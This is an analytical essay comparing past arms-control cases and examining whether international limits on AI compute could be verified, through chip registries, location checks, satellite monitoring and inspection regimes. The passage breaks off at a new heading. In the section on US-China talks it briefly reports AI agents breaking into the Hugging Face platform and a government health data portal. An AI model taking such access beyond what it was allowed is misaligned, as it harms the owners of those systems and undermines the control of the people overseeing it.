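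Iran blames the attacks for the loss of inspection. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November that Iran would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while others demanded details of its sites, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. Iran is right that inspectors could account for the uranium until the bombing began, and the attacks gave it reason to fear that information given to inspectors would help someone choose targets. But Iran's safeguards agreement has no exception for this, and Iran had chosen to end the monitoring of its centrifuge production years earlier.

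The Board's referral of Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 has not changed this. A similar referral in 2006 led within a year to sanctions that Russia and China were willing to vote for. This time both joined Iran in stating that the decision had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

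### Who or what broke the deal

The deal may have failed because the United States withdrew the sanctions relief that Iran received in return for complying. The order of events supports this explanation. Iran kept to the main limits while it was receiving relief and for a year afterwards, then broke them in announced steps as its oil income disappeared.

Pauly notes that Iran negotiated when its exports fell to about a million barrels a day before 2015, but expanded its nuclear programme when they fell to that level again and then much lower. He attributes the difference to the lack, the second time, of any believable promise that concessions would end the sanctions. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Trump also demanded far more than Obama had. Iran might have refused his twelve demands even if it had trusted him to end the sanctions.

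The other explanation is that a deal with temporary limits and reversible sanctions relief could not last. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, complained that it had not ended Iran's nuclear ambitions, its missile tests or its support for terrorism. Opponents saw little reason to continue sanctions relief when Iran would later be free to expand enrichment. Companies hesitated to invest because a president acting alone could expose them to American penalties again.

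This explains why the deal was so easy to leave, but not why it ended when it did. None of the main nuclear limits had expired by May 2018, and the next president could have used the remaining years to negotiate longer limits while the inspectors stayed in place.

More durable sanctions relief would have helped, but Obama could not have obtained a treaty or a law repealing the sanctions in 2015, because majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the deal. Even a treaty might not have lasted, since Trump left the INF Treaty a year after he left the Iran deal.

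The American withdrawal was the main cause of the deal's failure, though Iran's choice to enrich uranium to 60 percent made the failure far more dangerous.

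## Which conditions separate the successes from the failures

Few of these cases are pure successes or failures. The US-Soviet treaties and South Africa come closest to full success. Libya and Syria gave up most of what they had and hid the rest. Iran kept to the main limits for more than three years. Iraq disarmed but did not convince other countries that it had. North Korea built a bomb.

The table compares the cases on seven conditions. Prior willingness means a government had its own reasons to disarm or accept limits before outsiders made their final threat or offer.

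| Case | Prior willingness | Concert of major powers | Verifiable endpoint | Assurance that the government would survive | Inducements delivered | Outside knowledge of the programme | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet treaties | High | Not needed | Yes | Not at issue | Yes, matching cuts | Good | New Soviet leader in 1985 |
| South Africa | High from 1989 | No | Yes | Not at issue | Few for disarming | Poor | New president, and majority rule expected |
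| Libya | Partial | No, two allies | Yes | Yes, until 2011 | Mostly | Good on nuclear, poor on chemical | Not until 2011 |
| Syria | Low | Yes, until 2017 | For the declared stock | Implied, through Russia | Strikes called off | Good on the total, poor on hidden weapons | In 2024 |
| Iran | Partial | Yes, until 2018 | Yes, as numerical limits | Partial | Partly, until 2018 | Good | New president in 2013 |
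| Iraq | Low in 1991, higher later | Only at first | On paper | No | Almost none | Poor | By invasion in 2003 |
| North Korea | Partial | No | For the freeze only | Weak | Late and incomplete | Good at Yongbyon, poor elsewhere | Father to son in 1994 |

Several entries are debatable. Moscow and Washington worked together in 1977 to stop South Africa's nuclear test, but no joint policy of theirs led to South Africa's decision to disarm twelve years later. The Security Council united against Libya over the Lockerbie bombing, not over its weapons. Nobody promised Bashar al-Assad that he would stay in power, though he could reasonably expect Russia to protect him. Iraq's willingness is the hardest to rate. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) draws on the American weapons search after the invasion, which found that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume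 them once sanctions ended.

### What the successes had in common

A condition is necessary if no case succeeded without it, and sufficient if every case that had it succeeded. A concert of major powers was not necessary, since South Africa disarmed without one, and it was not sufficient, since Iraq faced a nearly united Security Council in 1991. Intrusive inspection was not sufficient either, since Iraq had more of it than any other country in the table.

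Good foreign intelligence is also not a necessary condition. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* rates it as poor on South Africa and Iraq and better on Libya and Iran, yet South Africa and Libya both gave up their weapons without being invaded first. Outside knowledge matters most when a government is deciding whether to admit to a weapons programme. South Africa had already decided to disarm, whereas Libya admitted its nuclear programme only after Britain and the United States had shown how much they knew.

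Two conditions come closer to being necessary. In all five full or partial successes, inspectors had something definite to confirm, such as a destroyed missile or a number of centrifuges. The government in each case also had some reason to believe that complying would not lead to its overthrow, or did not need that assurance. Iraq met neither condition. It had destroyed weapons in secret, so inspectors could no longer confirm that it had reached the endpoint set by the Security Council. North Korea had a weak form of both.

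But an endpoint depends partly on cooperation. South Africa had one because its officials kept logbooks and opened the vaults, and Iraq could have had one too if it had destroyed its weapons in front of inspectors.

A state's prior willingness to disarm seems to affect how honestly it declares its weapons more than whether it gives them up. Syria had little willingness, yet under pressure it gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals while lying about the rest. Libya was more willing and hid much less. South Africa was the most willing of the three and opened almost everything to inspectors, although it did not admit to having built bombs until 1993. Jentleson and Whytock suggest that willingness depends partly on influential people inside the target state, who can act as a "transmission belt" that carries foreign pressure to the leader, as Libya's reformers did, or as a "circuit breaker" that blocks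 it.

Inducements mattered most for keeping a bargain, and how much they mattered depended on what equipment and material the target still had. By the time NATO attacked Qaddafi's forces, the United States had held Libya's centrifuges for seven years, so he could not respond by restarting them. Iran had kept its centrifuges in storage, and North Korea had kept its reactor and fuel rods, so both could resume their nuclear work when the benefits stopped.

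A deal that leaves the equipment in place must therefore keep providing benefits for as long as it lasts. Removing the equipment avoids this problem, but it also takes away the target's best way to punish the other side for breaking a promise.

### Two meanings of regime change

"Regime change" can mean either an outside threat to overthrow a government or a change of government that has happened or is coming. The two have opposite effects on disarmament.

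A government that expects foreigners to overthrow it has little reason to make concessions. Following the political scientist Alexander George, Jentleson and Whytock distinguish demands that a state stop short of a goal or undo an action from demands that it replace its government. Under their criterion of proportionality, going from policy change to regime change crosses a crucial threshold. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin questioned whether regime change is harder to obtain, mainly because of Haiti, where a military junta gave up power in 1994. Jentleson and Whytock answer that Haiti is a poor example of success through limited threats because it took a full-scale American deployment.

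This threshold fits Iraq after 1991 and Libya in the 1980s, but it is less clear why dropping a demand for regime change helps. Pauly acknowledges that the target may give in because the demand is smaller, not because it finds the promise more believable. Both changed in Libya, so that case cannot show how much each mattered.

A new government, or one that expects to leave office, may find it easier to disclose a weapons program. F. W. de Klerk did not have to defend his predecessors' decisions, and Syria's new rulers could expose Assad's weapons without incriminating themselves. The invasion of Iraq also gave foreigners full access to the country's files and scientists, at enormous cost. But killing a leader is not enough to bring disclosure. Iran's supreme leader died in the strikes of February 2026, and the surviving government has told inspectors less than before.

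Political change may also help agreements begin. Jane Vaynman's doctoral thesis, *Enemies in Agreement* (2014), which her 2026 book builds on, used data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other causes, she found that both leadership changes and public unrest made agreements more likely. Vaynman explains that a state won't negotiate if it is sure its rival will cheat. Upheaval in the rival makes the state less sure, so it may risk a deal if the deal includes intrusive inspections. The INF Treaty fits this pattern, since American officials were still arguing in September 1987 about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

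Her results concern whether states sign agreements, not whether they keep them. Outsiders can also make little use of them, because a foreign government that tries to change a state's leadership will frighten the leaders it has to bargain with in the meantime.

### How inspection can reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman offer a reason why even willing states often fail to agree on inspection. A monitoring state needs to see enough to catch cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security and model it mathematically.

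In the model, one state may secretly build weapons and another watches it. Leaving out the discount for future periods, the watched state will comply if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states together, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

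As an invented example, suppose S is 20, G is 80 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the monitoring state needs at least a 28 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 69 percent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer inspection.

The model also has an upper limit on openness. Above it, the monitoring state learns so much from inspections that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. No deal is possible if the watched state has to exceed this limit to prove its compliance. The gap between the limit and the openness needed to prove compliance depends heavily on what else is at the inspected sites.

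In Iraq, Saddam Hussein could not reassure Washington about weapons without also revealing how he was guarded. The same security service hid the weapons programmes and protected him, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to organise his overthrow.

Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that Iraq would otherwise have had no reason to refuse full inspection and the war would not have happened. Saddam also expected sanctions to continue whatever he did, and the US-led coalition invaded even after he let inspectors back in.

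Their account fits the INF Treaty better. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice, then realised it could not accept them at its own missile plants. The final treaty limited permanent monitoring to one factory gate on each side. South Africa had fewer military secrets to protect because it dismantled its bombs before inspections began.

The trade-off also explains why the major powers limited large warships between the world wars but never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft. They could limit warships without inspectors because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies or aircraft would have required inspection, which British officials opposed partly because it would reveal how few military supplies Britain had.

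In 2019 Coe and Vaynman noted that inspections of Iran's military bases could reveal targets for a future attack. Iran now gives this reason for keeping inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites.

### How the cases compare with the wider record

Threats usually fail. Pauly cites three counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 and 31 percent of the time, and a fourth, not limited to the United States, in which stronger states got what they demanded 36 percent of the time. Jentleson and Whytock report that Art and Cronin found a 32 percent success rate across their own case studies and George's. These figures cover many kinds of demands, and researchers disagree about what counts as a success. The seven cases in the table are not a typical sample, since five of them succeeded at least partly.

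But the low rates may understate what threats achieve. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mainly by deterrence, so most of their successes are cases where they were never imposed. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against nuclear programmes a credible threat. Miller finds that since then, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred states from starting new ones.

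Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Seven depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea. The other three go ahead, and the United States imposes sanctions on them, which stop one. Counting only the imposed sanctions gives a success rate of one in three, although eight of the ten governments gave up.

Miller supports the argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. But a government that quietly drops the idea of building a bomb leaves little evidence of why. Countries that depended on the United States for trade often depended on it for protection too, so they had less need of a bomb. Miller reasonably counts this protection as part of what they stood to lose, but that makes the effect of sanctions alone hard to measure. For states already under sanctions, Miller (2019)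 recommends prompt relief, for instance through government export credits, and putting nuclear weapons ahead of other disputes.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes are no more likely than others to seek or get nuclear weapons. It argues that this is because such programmes attract monitoring and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. Outsiders' knowledge of a country's programme may therefore have much of its effect before a crisis begins.

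Most arms control agreements have much weaker monitoring than the ones in the table. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used an Uppsala University database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight. The highest level was independent verification, followed by states' own reports and then consultation alone. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements, about 50, had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

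The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so its categories need checking. For example, it lists the American-Soviet SALT talks as an achievement of independent inspection, but the first SALT agreement relied on satellites. An agreement without an oversight clause may also be easy to monitor from outside, as the naval treaties were. Still, the fall from 17 to zero is too large for a few doubtful classifications to explain.

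Wan and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to mutual trust at a time when both sides were highly vulnerable. This explanation fits the INF Treaty poorly. Both governments doubted each other when they signed it, and those doubts made the inspections valuable.

### How much seven cases can prove

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. The table has only seven cases, so many explanations will fit it equally well. The conditions also tend to occur together, as heavy sanctions, a new president and a better American offer did in Iran.

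Hindsight also affects the ratings. If a government is rated willing only because it disarmed, the rating cannot explain why it disarmed. Independent evidence of willingness is strong for de Klerk and the Soviet Union, but much weaker for Libya and Syria, whose internal records are missing or still under study.

Researchers also keep returning to the same countries. Pauly counts at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but studies only four countries in depth. Ndzana Ndzana (2024), in *Understanding coercive nuclear reversal dynamics*, asks the same questions about Iran, Libya and South Africa, all among Pauly's four. Agreement between such studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they covered different countries.

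The table's most important omissions are probably South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on American protection and gave up their nuclear weapons programmes with far less publicity than Libya. A comparison that included them might find that dependence on the state making the threat matters more than any condition in the table.

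## Whether limits on AI could be verified as weapons limits were

Most proposals for an AI agreement would have inspectors count AI chips, much as they counted missiles and centrifuges. These chips do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and they supply most of the compute, or processing power, that trains and runs AI systems. In a training run, thousands of them work together for weeks or months to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Running the finished model is called inference.

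*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating compute instead of data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict the sale of chips, and regulators can count calculations. The European Union already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But the EU relies on developers' own figures and has no independent technical way to check them.

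### What inspectors could confirm

A limit on the number of chips would be the easiest to verify. If a state agreed to destroy 100,000 listed chips, inspectors could watch all of them being shredded. Any chips the state kept could go into monitored data centres or stay switched off under seal.

Inspectors would have to check a limit on the size of training runs for as long as it lasted, as they did with Iran's cap on enrichment, because the same chips could start a forbidden run the next day. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one version, in which declared chips may run existing models but may not train large new ones. There is little agreement on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the most common kind of AI chip). Four set a ceiling on training, and the highest ceiling was a thousand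 times the lowest.

Limits on uses or capabilities are the hardest to verify. For example, a ban on models that can help someone make a biological weapon would need tests that reliably detect this ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks powerful AI would probably kill everyone, wants strict international limits. But MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research concedes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Inspectors in Iran had similar trouble verifying the ban on simulating bomb designs.

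*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from the IAEA. Inspectors would first check that a state used its declared compute as it said it had, and then that it has no undeclared compute. Weapons inspectors call these checks correctness and completeness.

### The proposed methods

Most of the proposed methods have a precedent in arms control:

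| Method | Closest arms control practice | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Numbering of Iran's centrifuge parts | Proposed, though customs data already reveal some smuggling |
| Location signals from chips | Tracking devices on Syria's chemical containers | Probably feasible, and before the US Congress |
| Data-centre inspection | Baseline inspections under the INF Treaty | Possible now, but no treaty provides for it |
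| Satellite and power monitoring | Satellite monitoring of missile bases | Researchers already use it to find large sites |
| Records kept by the chips | IAEA seals and cameras | Simple counters exist, but tamper-resistant ones are only proposed |
| Recording of network traffic | Monitoring of the Votkinsk factory gate | Proposed |
| Checks of declared workloads | Recalculation of South Africa's uranium output from plant logs | In research |
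| Whistleblowers and interviews | Interviews with weapons scientists | Available now, but untested for an AI treaty |

A registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. This is practical because few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could therefore track all new chips, or stop production if tracking failed. But a registry of new chips would not cover the millions that companies have already sold.

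A chip could also help verify its location by answering a coded question from a server, which times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could still extract a chip's secret key and fake its location.

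The US Congress may soon require such a check on exported chips. In early December 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law. The US semiconductor industry's association had called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Democratic congressman Bill Foster said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

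The proposed Chip Security Act would let officials choose audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that it requires only "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the INF Treaty supports the point, since its inspectors named a site only after they had landed.

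Satellites can find large data centres without the owner's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works well for sites that draw at least 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The 10,000-chip estimate comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Electricity records also narrow the search more for large sites than for small ones. Only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt.

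Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are doing. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but Nvidia built these for debugging, and Ansari considers them a weak defence against a determined cheat. According to one estimate he cites, secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres.

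Other designs leave the chips alone and monitor a data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes computing a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes while the owner kept the data. If inspectors later asked about a particular hour, the owner would have to produce data that matched the hash and show that the declared work accounted for that data.

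Inspectors could then repeat a random sample of the work to see whether they got the same result. If they check one task in every thousand, the chance that the sample includes none of the 10,000 tasks in a forbidden run is about one in 22,000. But in a data centre that does a million tasks a day, they would check 1,000, so an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about one false alarm a day. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a violation.

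People may be the best source of information in the short term. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for illegal chip exports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Such programmes work best where the law protects whistleblowers, which it did not in Assad's Syria.

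Baker and colleagues think that several of these methods, used together, could eventually make states confident in one another's compliance. They also expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers have developed those methods much further.

### What a missing 3 percent could do

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^26 operations or more. An H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so the smallest forbidden run would need:

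10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

Suppose a state declares a million such chips and the count may be off by 3 percent. That error could hide 30,000 chips, enough to finish the run in about 96 days. The error is therefore large enough to hide an entire violation, though the same percentage might not matter for rifles or artillery shells. South Africa's uranium waste created the same problem.

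An error of 3 percent is not especially pessimistic. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. A treaty would give inspectors access to sales records that Epoch lacks, so they should leave fewer chips unaccounted for.

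Some missing chips are broken, and many others belong to small companies that nobody has asked about their stock, so missing chips are not necessarily in a secret data centre. To use 30,000 of them for one training run, a state would need about 30 megawatts of power, fast connections between the chips and skilled staff who kept quiet. If the chips were all in one place, satellite images would probably reveal the site, unless the state had worked hard to hide it.

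More efficient algorithms weaken this safeguard, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The next table shows how many chips could do the job in the same 96 days:

| Operations needed | Chip-days | Chips needed | Share of a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 30,000 | 3 percent |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 300 | 0.03 percent |

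After a tenfold improvement, a secret site would need only about 3 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. After a hundredfold improvement, inspectors would have to account for all but 300 of the million chips. The strictest of the eight proposals already sets its ceiling at 10^24 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the threshold falls. This suggests that counting chips should start early, while a violation still needs a large building.

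### Differences from missiles and sarin

Missiles and sarin have almost no civilian use, so finding them where a state has declared none is strong evidence of a violation. AI chips in an undeclared building might only mean that a hospital or bank had bought some. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and their owners would not agree to destroy all of them. Inspectors would therefore have to judge how people use the chips, which is harder than counting them.

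A trained model is also much easier to copy than a weapon. Libya could not use its centrifuges once they had left the country, but a government that gives up a model could still keep a copy. The weights fit on storage drives that one person can carry, and nobody can prove that a government has deleted its last copy. MIRI thinks monitoring every copy of a deployed model might be possible if the weights are kept secure in a small number of data centres from the start.

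Inspectors would therefore need to catch a forbidden run before it finished. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that finding out after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". In the example above, other governments would have at most 96 days to respond, and fewer if inspectors noticed the run late. Under the Iran deal they had about a year.

Missile treaties could also define banned missiles by range and keep that definition for decades. An AI compute threshold would need repeated revision. Ansari notes that the compute used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, so ordinary commercial models soon exceed a fixed limit. One group of researchers has therefore recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. But better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

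Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run, by adapting an existing model, training a small one on the answers of a larger one, or giving a finished model more computing time on each problem. A limit on training would miss much of this progress.

### Whether monitoring would expose too many secrets

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies strongly to AI, because one data centre may contain trade secrets, customers' data and military work. Daley argues that better monitoring could make the problem worse, because the AI tools that help inspectors detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. Records of chip use over time might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. Governments could also store the records and analyse them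 later with better tools.

Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic. He relies on techniques that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to the other side without revealing the data. For example, an inspector could learn that a model had passed a safety test without seeing its weights. The developer would not see the test questions, so it could not train the model to pass. The non-profit group OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange in which each side kept its data private.

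Harack acknowledges that the existing technology might fail if the United States or China tried hard to break it. He proposes a neutral, jointly controlled data centre where both sides could check data against records made during the original work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report he worked on, also recommends such a centre. Cankaya's design goes further, since neither side would have to trust a chip the other made. Confidential data would never leave the monitored building, and several devices from different suppliers would check one another. He wants to use parts already on sale and keep the cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware. However, he asks other experts in the draft to find its mistakes, and nobody has built the full system.

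These designs could limit what inspectors learn directly, which is a good answer to the fear that inspectors would steal a model. They do less to address Daley's concern, because a rival can combine even a simple "yes" or "no" with satellite pictures, job advertisements and stolen files. But his vicious circle is a prediction, since no states have yet tried to monitor each other's AI. The American and Soviet governments overcame similar fears by keeping inspectors at the factory gate. An AI agreement could probably start most easily with commercial data centres. Leaving out military ones would protect the most sensitive secrets but create an obvious place to cheat.

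### Who would inspect

Three more teams from the two-day Uppsala research event of April 2026 compared how arms control agreements organise inspections, using a database of 99 verification provisions from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, distinguishes three kinds of inspector: the parties themselves, a new organisation that the agreement creates, and an existing organisation.

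*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 provisions in two-party agreements. In agreements with more members, they do so under 53 percent of provisions, and organisations handle the rest. Organisations are responsible for inspections under only 21 percent of all 99 provisions, but under 9 of the 13 that deal with challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that organisations use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties do, and conclude that an AI agreement with many members needs its own inspectorate. Chennery and colleagues would build one in the long run but start with governments overseeing their own laboratories. Treaties between states offer little evidence about how well such oversight would work.

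*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. START I scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57, the INF Treaty at 54 and the Iran deal at 49. The treaty banning biological weapons scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the team attributes to the politics of each negotiation. The team expects lighter checks for AI, such as required reports and inspections that follow a warning sign, because deep access to models and training data would be hard to get.

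These results describe what treaties say and do not show whether the inspections worked. The team chose the weights in its score, giving the number of provisions and the depth of access the most influence. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17, although it lets its main parties inspect one another's stations whenever they like. The data end in 2015, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 agreements while the other two teams count 31. The finding about challenge inspections is weakly supported because it rests on 13 cases.

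Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspectorate that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, without any government having to accuse another. This would have helped in Syria, where no state ever demanded a challenge inspection. But it would work only if the monitoring produced few false alarms, and nobody yet knows how many to expect.

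The new organisation would also have trouble hiring. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to the same team, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits them to seven years of service. An AI inspectorate would need to keep its staff longer than that and retrain them often, since the team expects the technology to change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

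## Whether states would have reasons to accept and keep AI limits

Inspectors could probably verify some limits on AI, but governments would have to accept the limits first. Libya, Syria and Iran accepted arms control limits under pressure from much stronger states. No state has that much power over the United States or China, which lead in AI and can both veto action in the Security Council. They would have to restrain themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1987 INF Treaty.

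### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first session on AI's risks and benefits around their September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and as he left, both governments announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next session due in November.

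The US and Chinese announcements of the talks, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in the name. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls them the AI Dialogue. Bessent said the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November he added methods of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the talks could contribute to global rules, in which China wants the United Nations to have the central role.

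The incident channel is the most practical part. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the two governments would likely use it if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to Australia, a government health data portal. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel.

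Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged messages through a permanent link, and inspectors could check those messages by counting missiles. A government warned about a runaway AI agent will have no similar way to check the warning.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, because an attack looks the same whether a person or a program approved it.

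Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. Fudan University (2026), commenting on Trump's May visit to Beijing, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Events so far support McGuire. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

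The gap between the two countries also makes matching limits harder to negotiate than they were in 1987. If both stopped where they are, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and China would have to accept second place. China refuses to limit its nuclear weapons until the United States and Russia have made large cuts, and it could make the same demand about AI chips.

### Willing companies and an unwilling president

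Some builders of the most advanced AI asked for a slower pace in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, companies coordinate how fast they advance, and governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

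Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Three days later he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit. In Shenzhen, Trump said that AI was almost entirely good but needed careful handling, and that he would not allow "globalist" regulation of it (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

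The companies' willingness to accept limits does not mean the American government is willing. If Anthropic slows down, China still has no promise that OpenAI or a military laboratory will do the same. A government that signs a treaty is responsible for every company in its territory and has police and courts to make them comply. Much of what the companies offered also depended on others. Anthropic acted alone only on the evaluators, because it needs its competitors for coordination and governments for global cooperation.

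Still, it could make a future agreement easier, because companies that want limits will lobby less against them, and their engineers may be more willing to report violations. These companies resemble the Libyan reformers, who could not disarm their country themselves but made it easier for Muammar Qaddafi to do so.

Xi sounds more willing than Trump to accept AI limits. He asked at both summits for AI to remain under human control. But almost any government could agree to that, and it would not require China to switch off any chips. China's willingness will be easier to judge when someone proposes a limit that would make it give something up.

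### What a state that paused would fear

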